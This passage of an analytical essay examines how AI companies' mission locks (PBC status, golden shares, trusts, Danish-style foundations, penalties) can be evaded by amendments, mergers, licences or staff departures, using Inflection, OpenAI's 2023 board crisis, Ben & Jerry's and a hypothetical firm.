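| Non-exclusive licence | The board, or managers if it has delegated the decision |
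| Pledge of assets to a lender | The board alone |
| Employees leaving for another company | Nobody |

Under section 272, a board can pledge all the company's assets without a stockholder vote. Since 2023, it can in some circumstances also hand the pledged assets to an unpaid lender without a vote. These powers matter because AI companies borrow heavily to pay for data centres.

OpenAI's Foundation has better protection than the statute provides, because any sale of *material* assets needs its approval. But OpenAI could argue that a non-exclusive licence isn't a sale, since the company would still own everything it owned before. At Anthropic, the founders' votes could be enough to approve a sale once the board proposed it, as with a merger.

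No default rule stops staff from leaving together. California, where both companies have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees still can't legally take trade secrets such as code or model weights, so a company hiring a whole team has a reason to buy a licence to them too.

### How Microsoft took on Inflection's work

Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, was a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its founders, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), wrote in *An Inflection point* that they chose this form because the moment called for a "safety-first approach". The company's stated purpose included improving human well-being and "working for the common good". The founders called PBCs only a modest step in the right direction.

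Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, but its chatbot, Pi, never attracted many users. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* divides this into $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and around $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion with pay packages included.

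The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described the arrangements in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (CMA, 2024). The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept its technology and could license it to others. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Microsoft also extended Inflection's credit and lent some of the departed staff back to help their replacements.

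Inflection and its equity holders gave the waiver. Delaware's statute probably did not require a stockholder vote on the deal, but Microsoft still paid for the owners' agreement not to sue. The owners had little reason to refuse. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, Inflection planned to use the proceeds and its remaining cash to pay investors $1.10 or $1.50 for every dollar they had invested.

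The deal required no change to Inflection's purpose. The company appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. In August 2024, it announced limits on free use of Pi to save computing power. Its former staff continued developing consumer AI at Microsoft, where Inflection's public benefit clause didn't apply.

There is no sign that Inflection had an independent guardian. If it had, the guardian's most useful power would have been a veto over licences, because without a licence Microsoft would have faced the lawsuits it was trying to avoid. But the guardian could not have stopped staff from resigning, so a veto might have kept the technology at a company with a struggling product and almost nobody left to improve it.

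Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business by hiring Inflection's staff, since the employees had individually chosen to resign and no job offer depended on anyone else accepting. The CMA looked at the substance of the deal and disagreed. It reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so a team with its shared know-how can amount to a business even if the buyer takes nothing else. It still cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

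A guardian can't rely on that approach in Delaware, where courts judge a transaction by the section of the statute the company used. Competition regulators don't consider what happened to a company's mission either, but a drafter could borrow their test and require the guardian's consent to any set of agreements that lets another company continue the locked company's work, even if no one calls it a sale.

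### Five days at OpenAI

Inflection's leaders arranged their own departure, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave while the nonprofit's directors were trying to keep control of the company.

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that evening that he was quitting, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the next morning Microsoft had set up a subsidiary for the two men and anyone who followed them, as Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. On Sunday Altman met the directors at OpenAI's office, but they did not reinstate him. By then they had replaced Mira Murati, whom they had appointed interim chief executive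 on Friday.

By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman, said publicly that he regretted it. The researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post, "There will be no OpenAI left to govern" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The board gave in after five days.

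The letter said that Microsoft had promised every employee a job. Microsoft was also ready to take over the equity stakes of those who moved, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion, or an average of about $32 million each if all 770 had gone. Gulf News attributes the $25 billion estimate to an OpenAI co-founder, while The American Bazaar attributes it to Microsoft. Employees who leave a start-up normally give up some of the shares that made the job attractive, so Microsoft's readiness to take over their stakes made the threat to leave far more believable.

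Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports. A large investor in a locked company thus has a strong incentive to hire its staff if the guardians do something drastic, even if it would prefer that they stay.

Formally, the directors could have stopped almost anything OpenAI did as a company. They could refuse to sell assets, grant new licences or reappoint Altman. They could not stop employees from resigning or Microsoft from using the technology it had already licensed. Nadella boasted that year that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data. OpenAI had its best chance to limit Microsoft's power when it negotiated the licence, and by the time of the crisis it was too late. It could have asked for a clause suspending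 Microsoft's rights if Microsoft hired a large part of OpenAI's staff, although competition law might have restricted such a clause.

According to the staff letter, which Money Central reproduced, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees cited this as proof that the directors were unfit. The directors' position is quite defensible for a charity, though. OpenAI's purpose was to benefit humanity, and a charity that came to think its own company was dangerous should be willing to close it.

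Closing OpenAI would not have ended the work. The directors had to choose between Altman leading a company under a nonprofit and Altman leading much the same team at Microsoft with no nonprofit above it. If they distrusted him, the second was probably worse. Guardians can credibly threaten to shut a company down only if the work wouldn't resume elsewhere.

Nobody knows how many employees would have moved. The letter said that they "may choose to resign" and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands, but signing it was much easier than moving. Microsoft would have had to absorb hundreds of people, rebuild systems and reassure customers while OpenAI's lawyers looked for misused secrets. A board with more money and a better explanation for the dismissal might have waited. OpenAI's board had given the staff few reasons to side with it, and Nadella testified that he couldn't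 get clear answers from the directors either.

Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while they and several leading safety researchers left. That describes the result fairly, but safety might not have fared better if the directors had done nothing. The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive is weak when the staff prefer him and another employer will pay them to follow him.

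### When the owner controls the asset

When guardians sit inside a larger group, the parent company can move assets out of their control. The best-known case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to have an independent board whose members would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

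In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Critics of the decision organized a boycott of Unilever. Its shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, which took $20 billion to $26 billion off its market value, by Gioino's account. State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of their holdings. The dispute probably explains only part of the fall in the share price, because Unilever also warned about rising costs in that first week and made an unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022.

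In 2022, Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent board by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to stop. The board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, and the two sides settled. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business. The board's powers went with the brand, so its decisions could no longer hurt the rest of Unilever.

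Ben & Jerry's board had authority over the brand's mission, but Unilever held the assets and completed the transfer before a court had decided whether the board's rights covered it. An express veto over any licence or sale of the trademark would have given the board a much stronger case against the permanent licence. The veto would not have stopped the spin-off, which left the board's authority over Ben & Jerry's intact but put the parent beyond its reach. The owner of a locked AI subsidiary could similarly take a permanent licence to the subsidiary's models for its other businesses, then sell the subsidiary along with its guardians.

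DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, never obtained a comparable board. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million and promised its founders an ethics board as part of the deal. They soon wanted more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one idea they had pursued was a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google funded the research during the years of talks, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt to it. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research team.

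No guardian could have stopped any of this, because Google owned DeepMind and had to consent to any independence it gained. DeepMind's founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have had to abandon their technology and find someone else to pay for computing power. OpenAI's staff had a much better alternative in Microsoft, which already had a licence to the models they had built. DeepMind's founders had the most influence before they sold the company, and they sold it in exchange for a promised ethics board whose powers they did not control. One of them, Suleyman, later chose PBC status for Inflection and then left the company for Microsoft.

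### What advance notice is worth

Anthropic must give its trust advance notice of some transfers. loops gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares.

Notice gives the trustees time to persuade or replace their directors, but it doesn't let them block a transfer themselves. The 2024 charter that AI Lab Watch obtained gave them only five days' notice for stock carrying half the votes. If notice arrived on a Friday evening, they would have until Wednesday to read the contracts, take advice and get the board to meet.

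The listing may have made the notice about shares almost useless. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general votes, so all other shares together carry 49.9%. If the new charter keeps the 50% threshold and counts votes in this way, an investor could buy every Class A share without triggering it. Only a transfer of the founders' share could trigger it. A drafter who adds a high-vote share should recalculate every threshold that refers to voting power.

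The notice about models is more useful, but a reader should check how the charter defines its terms. "Transfer" might or might not include placing weights on a cloud supplier's servers, or licensing a copy that a customer runs itself. The charter also needs a way to update its definition of a capable model as the technology improves. A fixed test could soon cover every product the company sells, and the trustees might then miss the important notice among all the others.

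Wrongly handing over model weights is also harder to correct than most corporate mistakes. A court can sometimes unwind a share sale, but it can't be sure of retrieving every copy of a file. This is a good argument for requiring the guardian's consent, not just notice, before a company gives an outsider control of its most capable weights.

Neither example covers competitors hiring staff away. If half of Anthropic's researchers took jobs at a competitor, the move would not transfer a model or any shares, and the trustees might learn of it from the news. The trustees could ask for a report whenever resignations passed a set number, but by then it would be hard to do much about them.

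The company can also lose its computing contracts, usually because it stops paying. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before the listing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Trustees who supported a long delay to a new model would have to consider whether the company could keep paying. If it defaulted, a supplier might be free to offer the same computers to a less cautious rival, and no notice right would prevent that.

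### Whether staff can defend a mission

Staff who can defeat guardians by threatening to leave might also use that threat to support them. Many of the employees who signed the 2023 letter evidently thought they were defending the mission, because the letter accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission". Google provides a clearer example. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, although no charter provision or guardian required it to stop.

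That episode cost Google little, however, because the contract was small compared with its other business. Staff who want to stop an AI company's most profitable product would be asking for much more and risking more. Microsoft was willing to protect the wealth of OpenAI employees who followed Altman, but a group that left because a company was moving too fast would need an employer willing to replace shares worth billions of dollars and sell less AI. Safety-minded staff may find good jobs individually, but another company is unlikely to offer to hire them all.

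Staff who would object are also likely to be a minority. When a few of them resign, those who remain are on average less inclined to object, which is part of what Fried thinks happened at OpenAI. People who leave don't necessarily build a stronger lock elsewhere. Gioino notes Fried and Reiter's finding that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a guardian structure at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, who had also worked at OpenAI, did create one, but their departure didn't strengthen OpenAI's lock and gave OpenAI a new competitor.

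Employees can defend a mission more reliably by voting than by threatening to quit. Anthropic's Class E stock gives them votes on "certain limited matters", so a researcher can oppose a change on those matters without giving up a salary or finding hundreds of colleagues willing to do the same. But if those matters don't include the sale or licensing of the company's main models, employees who object to such a deal would still have to threaten to quit.

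## Choosing provisions that close each route

Employee votes, guardian vetoes and notices to attorneys general each cover only some of the six routes. A drafter therefore has to combine provisions and check each combination for the easiest route it leaves open.

The table compares seven provisions, assuming they are worded roughly as suggested below. "Blocks" means nobody can use the route without the consent of a guardian or an outside body. "Hinders" means the route takes more votes, time or money. "Breaches only" means the provision helps only when someone breaks another rule.

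| Provision | Charter amendment | Stockholder override | Loss of PBC status | Merger or reincorporation | Conversion of nonprofit control | Departure of staff and assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share with a full veto | Blocks | Open | Blocks | Blocks | Open | Blocks asset deals, not resignations |
| Higher vote to leave PBC status | Hinders | Open | Hinders | Hinders | Open | Open |
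| Override by separate groups after a wait | Open | Hinders | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Outside body's consent to the guardian's surrender | Open | Open | Open | Open | Blocks | Open |
| Published documents and advance notice | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders asset deals |
| Named parties who can sue | Breaches only | Breaches only | Breaches only | Breaches only | Breaches only | Breaches only |
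| Penalties for removing the lock | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders |

### A golden share with a full veto

A golden share is only as strong as its list of vetoes. To the clause proposed for Tern, an AI company should add a paragraph on its technology, which forbids the company, without the guardian's consent, to:

> (d) sell, lease, pledge or exclusively license any of its most capable models, give an outsider control of a copy, or make any set of agreements that lets another company continue its main work.

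The charter can let the guardian update the list of those models each year. The charter should exempt ordinary customer access, and storage on a supplier's servers where the company keeps control, so that the guardian doesn't have to approve routine business.

This share does nothing if stockholders can replace the people who run the guardian, or if those people agree to give it up. It also cannot keep staff from leaving.

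Some companies outside AI use golden shares as part of steward ownership, in which the people who run a business hold its votes but cannot sell them for a profit. In the version the Purpose Foundation describes, these stewards hold 99% of the control rights, and an independent nonprofit holds the other 1%, which carries a veto. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership* gives Sharetribe in Finland and Ecosia in Germany as examples. The practice is still rare, and Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes that EU countries have no dedicated legal form for it.

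*Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines the charters of the only two US companies then using the model, Ziel and Creative Action Network, both Delaware PBCs. In each, insiders hold the voting shares, investors hold preferred shares with no ordinary votes, and a foundation holds the golden share. The foundation can veto a sale or liquidation of the company or its assets, a change to the public benefit, and changes to the rights of the share classes. A merger with an empty subsidiary might not count as any of these, so an AI company that copies the list should add the words about mergers and conversions.

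No court had tested the model when Thomas wrote, but he thought the vetoes would probably stand, since no public policy guarantees stockholders the right to sell a company or amend its charter. Bankruptcy is the exception, because federal courts have sometimes refused to enforce a golden share that could stop a company from filing. It is safer to leave such filings out of the veto, although a bankruptcy court could then approve a sale of the company's models over the guardian's objection.

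The share can also fail because of its holder. Thomas points out that a foundation might close, change its policies or raise its fees once the company depends on it. Under the two charters, a company that cannot find an eligible replacement may have to redeem the share, which would end the lock. A drafter can avoid this by naming two successors in advance, having a court choose a new holder if both decline, and giving the original holder an endowment at the start.

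The guardian also needs oversight. At the Purpose Foundation, which holds veto shares in companies worldwide, a council elected by those companies' entrepreneurs must consent before the foundation changes the principles it enforces. This protects the companies from sudden policy changes, but it would be a poor model for an AI company because it gives the people being supervised a say in the supervisor's rules.

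Thomas is most comfortable with vetoes that need no judgment, such as a duty to refuse every sale. An AI company's guardian can't work entirely that way, because some licences and mergers would help the mission. But its own documents could require it to refuse any change to the purpose or to its share, and let it use judgment only on deals. The guardian's directors could then be pressured on fewer decisions.

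Even a perfect veto does not cover ordinary management decisions. Thomas uses the online marketplace Etsy, which had no golden share, to show how much these decisions can change. In 2017 Etsy's board replaced the chief executive after investors complained about slow growth, and the company disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission. A golden share with the usual list of vetoes would not have stopped either decision. To prevent such changes, a guardian also needs the right to elect directors.

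### Higher votes and separate groups

A higher threshold for leaving PBC status is the simplest provision to write. The charter can require, say, 75% of all votes to amend, repeal or waive the public benefit provisions, "whether by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise". That hinders all three routes, although large voting blocs and new shares can still supply the votes needed, as they could at Tern.

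It also relies on people who may change their minds. Stockholders generally owe nobody a duty when they vote to amend a company's constitution (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2025). The same article argues that trusts protect a purpose better because the law leaves little scope to alter it. That advantage disappears if the trust agreement contains a power to amend, as Anthropic's does.

If investors insist on an override, its design matters more than the percentage of votes it requires. Suppose founders hold 30 of a company's 100 votes, investors 50 and employees 20. An override that needs 75% of all votes could pass with the founders' votes and 45 of the investors', so the employees would have no influence. Blocking it would take more than 25 votes. If the override instead needs two thirds of each group, it could pass with fewer votes in total, about 67, but just over a third of the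 employees, with about 7 votes, could block it.

Both tests should apply together, whereas Anthropic's earlier charter treated them as alternatives. Each group also needs a definition that the company can't manipulate. If "employees" means anyone who holds a certain class of stock, a board could issue that stock to its allies.

The charter or trust agreement could impose a waiting period by requiring two votes twelve months apart, keeping the guardians in office with full powers until the second, and excluding shares issued in between from the second vote. Stockholders could still remove guardians who had behaved unreasonably for years, but they couldn't use the override to force the release of one delayed model. The wait should therefore be longer than any delay the guardians are likely to impose. A year may be too long if the guardians are doing serious harm, so a court should be able to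 suspend them sooner for misconduct.

### Outside consent in Danish foundations

A guardian's veto offers little protection if the guardian can sell it. OpenAI's Foundation must notify the attorneys general before some decisions of this kind, but the attorneys general cannot block them. A stronger provision would require an attorney general's written consent before the guardian gives up its share, and would treat silence as refusal. The guardian should be a charity, because that gives the attorney general authority over it. Even then, an elected official might approve a bad deal or not want the job.

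Denmark has long experience with this kind of supervision. Its enterprise foundations own or control businesses and have no owners themselves. The current statute, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, requires a foundation's assets to be irrevocably separate from the founder's. Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024), in *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*, explain that founders cannot keep a veto over changes to the purpose, and founders and their families together cannot hold a majority on the board.

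A state authority must approve any amendment of the foundation's statutes and any decision that might endanger the foundation or its compliance with them. On the prevailing view, the authority may allow a new purpose only if the old one has become impossible or clearly unsuitable, although some scholars think good reasons are enough. It can also remove board members, but Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, says the authority rarely replaces a board and checks only whether foundations obey the law and their charters. A similar authority for AI companies could stop a guardian from surrendering control, but it would not decide whether a model was safe to release.

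The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company, which has 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings. The foundation's *Articles of Association* forbid it to sell the holding company and require it to prevent the holding company from selling its Class A shares in Novo Nordisk. The foundation must also vote against any proposal to narrow Novo Nordisk's stated purposes unless two thirds of its board and the Danish authorities have agreed. These rules bind the foundation, so investors in Novo Nordisk cannot remove them by vote.

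The articles also let the foundation give up control in connection with a merger or a sale of new shares, if the board thinks this is necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Giving up control requires two thirds of the foundation's board and the state's consent, whereas changing the foundation's own objects requires a unanimous board. If twelve directors vote, one can block a change of purpose, but it takes five to block the loss of control. A drafter should compare these two thresholds in any lock, because a guardian that has lost control can do little to protect the purpose.

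The brewer Carlsberg has the older foundation, which dates from 1876. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's five directors. Under the Carlsberg Foundation's charter, an amendment needs approval from all five directors, the academy and the state authority. The foundation must always hold at least 51% of the votes in the parent company and may not endanger that majority by selling shares, voting to issue new ones or "by any other means whatsoever".

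That wording is excellent, but another article of the same charter provides a way around it. The parent may move its brewing business into a subsidiary, which may then merge or issue shares until the foundation no longer controls it. This is allowed only if the board considers it necessary for the brand and the business, and if the foundation keeps enough influence to preserve the brand and continue brewing in Denmark.

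The lock has loosened over time, as the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024) recounts:

- From 1970 the foundation had to own at least 51% of the share capital.
- In 2000 an amendment added the subsidiary exception.
- In 2007 the minimum fell to just over 25% of the capital, with 51% of the votes.
- In 2013 the separate minimum for capital disappeared, and only the voting requirement remained.

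The last two changes were meant to help the company raise money. Carlsberg (2007) said that year's amendment would let it double its share capital, and in 2008 it used this freedom to buy part of the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Several independent bodies had to approve each change, and they did. Requiring outside consent therefore didn't prevent amendments to the lock, but it may have helped preserve the important part, because the foundation kept its majority of the votes when it gave up its share of the capital.

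A US company can't easily copy the form. US tax law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock, with a narrow exception for foundations that own all of it.

### What studies found about foundation-owned firms

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical comparison. Thomsen estimates that they account for about 5% of Danish employment and 70% of the stock market's value. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms.

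Much of that gap may arise because founders usually donate a company that is already established, so the weakest young firms never enter the foundation-owned group. The study therefore also compared firms' odds of closing or being taken over in a given year, allowing for size, industry and profitability. It estimated that these odds were about 36% lower for foundation-owned firms than for others, but found no statistically significant difference between foundation-owned and family firms. A committed owner seems to help a company last, and that owner may not have to be a foundation.

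Thomsen's review describes a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, in which the large ones earned better returns on their assets than other large firms, while the small ones did worse than other small firms. Sales grew more slowly overall. An earlier comparison of 171 listed companies found those under foundation control about as efficient as the rest. Companies rarely move into or out of foundation ownership, so researchers have few before-and-after cases and cannot easily show that the ownership caused these results.

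A company can also survive without keeping its mission. More relevantly, IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned firms in 28 countries scored about 8 percentage points higher on ratings of environmental, social and governance performance. Those ratings cover general conduct and don't test whether a firm would give up its most profitable product for its purpose. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists partly to support a drug business, so making profits usually serves its purpose. An AI company's safety mission will conflict with its profits more often.

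### Publication, notice and named enforcers

Requiring the company to publish its governing documents would have exposed xAI's exit within days, though it blocks nothing by itself. The requirement should cover the charter, the trust agreement, voting agreements and any contract that gives the guardian rights. A bare duty to publish is easy to ignore. Thomas cites a 2015 study that found only 8% of benefit corporations had produced their legally required reports.

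The charter can bar the company from filing an amendment, completing a merger or transferring a listed model until 60 days after it publishes the full terms. Directors who went ahead sooner would be breaking the charter, which is much easier to prove than a failure to balance interests. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and the guardian, not the company's managers, should decide what is urgent.

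Someone must then be able to go to court. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia provides for this better than Anthropic does. In 2022 its founding family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carries no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on climate change. The trust must approve changes to the company's charter, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022). Fast Company Middle East reports that an independent "Protector" can monitor the trust and enforce its purpose. Patagonia also says the trust's stock can never be sold.

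Separating votes from money removes the usual reason to sell out, because the trustees would gain nothing from a higher price, but it doesn't make them independent of the founders. Fortune (2022) observed that the family had given away the profits but kept strong control of the company. The arrangement is only four years old, and its main test will come when people outside the family's circle run the trust.

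A purpose trust for an AI company could name a Protector too, and its terms should specify who appoints, pays and removes that person. If the trustees can do all three, the Protector will be a weak check on them. Danish law lets a founder create a related check. A foundation's beneficiaries normally can't sue, but the founder can enable someone to do so by writing the statutes to give that person a special interest.

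In Delaware, a drafter has to work around the 2% ownership test for suits over a PBC's balancing duty. The company can make specific promises in a contract with the guardian, such as completing certain tests before a release or publishing its documents, and name a second organization that may enforce them. Neither would need to own 2% of the stock to sue for breach of contract. The contract should provide for court orders enforcing these promises, because a safety group would struggle to prove a financial loss, and should set aside money for legal costs. It should also require the second organization's consent to any change or cancellation, so that the company and the guardian can't cancel it between themselves.

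### Penalties and asset locks

A penalty can make a route unprofitable when nobody has the power to close it. For example, the charter could require the company to issue new shares to a safety charity if it drops the lock. Suppose that stockholders expect removal to raise the company's value by a fraction g, and that the charity would receive a fraction p of the enlarged company. The existing stockholders gain nothing if

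p ≥ g / (1 + g).

If removing the mission lock would raise the company's value by 20%, the charity must receive at least a sixth of the company for the penalty to deter removal. If removal would double the value, the charity must receive at least half. A small penalty therefore works only when the company has little to gain from removal. Otherwise, the company may accept the penalty and remove the lock anyway.

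Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual payment far larger than any likely loss, so a right attached to shares or a licence that simply ends is a safer penalty. According to Thomas, the founder of the White Dog Café in Philadelphia licensed the restaurant's name on condition that the licensee use renewable energy and buy fair-trade ingredients. A guardian that owned an AI company's brand or some essential software could license it on similar terms.

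Thomas proposes another trigger, which could take effect even if no one had removed the lock. If a company missed agreed measures of its social impact, its non-voting investors could demand their money back or vote in the next election of directors. They would need enough votes to affect the result. Two million investor shares would carry only a sixth of the votes if the founders held ten million shares, but two thirds if the founders held one million. The proposal assumes that investors care about the mission. At an AI company, it would usually be better to give the extra votes to the guardian and have an outside expert decide whether the company had missed its targets.

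The UK's rules for community interest companies instead limit what anyone can gain by abandoning the purpose. Parliament has allowed these companies, which are mostly small, since 2005. They may transfer assets for less than full value only for the community's benefit or to another body with the same restriction. Those with shareholders can normally pay out no more than 35% of distributable profits as dividends. A regulator supervises them and must approve changes to their objects. They can dissolve or convert into certain other restricted forms, such as a charity, but not into ordinary companies.

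This asset lock protects money better than it protects technology. A community interest company could sell an AI model to anyone who paid its full value, and the buyer could then use the model as it liked, although the proceeds would remain locked. Koele's *Stewardship Ownership Foundation* classes the veto share as a mission lock, Patagonia's split of votes and money as an asset lock, and the Danish foundation as both. An AI company worried about misuse of its models needs a mission lock first, and an asset lock mainly to reduce the temptation to break the mission lock.

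### Adding provisions one at a time

Heron, a hypothetical AI company, is a Delaware PBC with 100 million votes. Its founders hold 40 million, investors 45 million and employees 15 million. The charter states a safety purpose and adds nothing to Delaware's default rules. The investors want to remove the purpose.

1. With the bare charter, the cheapest route is to drop PBC status. The investors need just over 5 million employee votes to reach a majority, which can elect a willing board and then approve the change.

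2. Heron requires 75% of all votes to change its purpose, public benefit provisions, share classes, voting rights or the amendment clause itself. The investors and employees have only 60 million votes between them. They can still merge Heron with an empty subsidiary, which takes just over 50 million.

3. Heron extends the 75% rule to mergers and conversions. The cheapest route is now an asset deal. A majority can elect directors who license Heron's best model to another company that the investors own, and the purpose clause stays where it is.

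4. Heron issues a golden share with the full veto to a new charity, which has five directors. The licence now needs the charity's consent. The investors offer the charity $2 billion for its share, and three of its directors are enough to accept.

5. The charity's documents now require a unanimous board and the attorney general's written consent before it can give up the share. The investors object that nobody can remove a bad guardian, and Heron agrees to let 75% of all votes replace the charity's directors. This override becomes the cheapest route, because the founders and investors have 85 million votes and need nobody else.

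6. Heron adds a requirement for two thirds of each group, in two votes a year apart. Just over 5 million employee votes can now block the override. It is easier for the company's managers to give a partner a copy of the model quietly, call it technical cooperation and hope that the charity doesn't find out.

7. Heron must now publish such agreements 60 days before they take effect, and a second safety organization can sue if it doesn't. A secret transfer becomes risky. The cheapest route left is for a rival to hire the research team, which needs no vote and no consent.

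8. Heron adds penalties. Every licence it grants ends if the licensee hires more than a fifth of its researchers within a year, provided that competition law allows the clause. If anyone removes the lock, a charity receives a fifth of Heron's shares. Researchers can still leave and rebuild their work elsewhere, but a partner can no longer take most of them and keep using Heron's models.

After the eighth step, the investors' easiest option may be to influence who joins the charity's board. If the directors approved every request, most of the provisions would be useless even though they remained in place. Heron can bar the company and its investors from nominating, paying or later employing the charity's directors, and can require the charity to publish its reasons whenever it consents to a change. Those rules would make a compliant board less likely and easier to notice, but they cannot guarantee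 that the directors will refuse when they should.

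## Estimating what each closure costs in fundraising

Each of Heron's eight steps made its purpose harder to remove, but most also took something away from potential investors. Those investors can refuse to invest, pay less per share, or invest only if the company loosens the lock.

The cost of a lower price is easy to estimate. If a lock makes investors pay a fraction d less for each share, the company must issue more shares to raise the same sum M. At the price investors pay, the extra shares are worth

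d × M.

A company that raises $200 million at a 10% discount gives away about $20 million of extra stock. The discount also lowers the price of existing holders' shares, but that costs them money only when they sell. A lock therefore costs a company more the more often it needs new equity, and most AI developers need it every year.

### The conditions OpenAI's investors set

OpenAI's early investors accepted terms that look very unfavorable on paper. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI warned every investor in its for-profit subsidiary that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft still invested $1 billion in 2019 and later committed up to $13 billion.

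By October 2024 OpenAI needed larger sums, and investors had become more demanding. They put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The New York Times, which had reviewed the documents, reported that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. If it missed that deadline, OpenAI would have owed the investors cash while spending far more than it earned.

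SoftBank set a similar condition in spring 2025. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, the two deals meant that OpenAI could lose $20 billion of new money and see another $6.6 billion turn into debt if it did not restructure in time. No other AI company's investors have tied such a clear sum to removing part of a mission lock.

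Investors paid mainly for the end of the profit caps, since the October 2025 recapitalization left the nonprofit in control of the board. When SoftBank first signed, OpenAI was also planning to end nonprofit control. SoftBank therefore probably got less than it had expected, but it still completed its investment in full that December.

This suggests that a ceiling on returns deters large investors more than a guardian does. That is plausible, because a cap removes the high returns that justify a risky investment, whereas a guardian may never intervene. But the investors may have thought these guardians harmless, since Altman had helped to choose them. They also could not choose freely between a locked company and an unlocked one. Fried told Gioino that nobody ever thought the structure of OpenAI's for-profit arm was ideal, but that it was the best available given the constraints. Directors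 with a recent record of stopping products might have cost OpenAI much more funding.

### What buyers paid for Anthropic's shares

Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed the control held by its founders and by the trust. On the cover of its registration statement, it called its governance structure "novel" and pointed readers to a separate group of risk factors about it.

Demand was nonetheless strong. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Eight days later, it priced 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic 2026). This raised $81.3 billion, compared with the roughly $61 billion the planned sale would have raised at the middle of its price range. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and selling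 shareholders received the rest.

(The estimate of about $72 a share in the discussion of who can sue divided the smaller total by all the shares sold and was too low. At $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, and 2% of the company is worth about $30 billion.)

Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Investors in a private round in May had valued the company at $965 billion. The shares closed their second day of trading at $88.91, 7% above the offer price, so Anthropic could probably have charged a little more.

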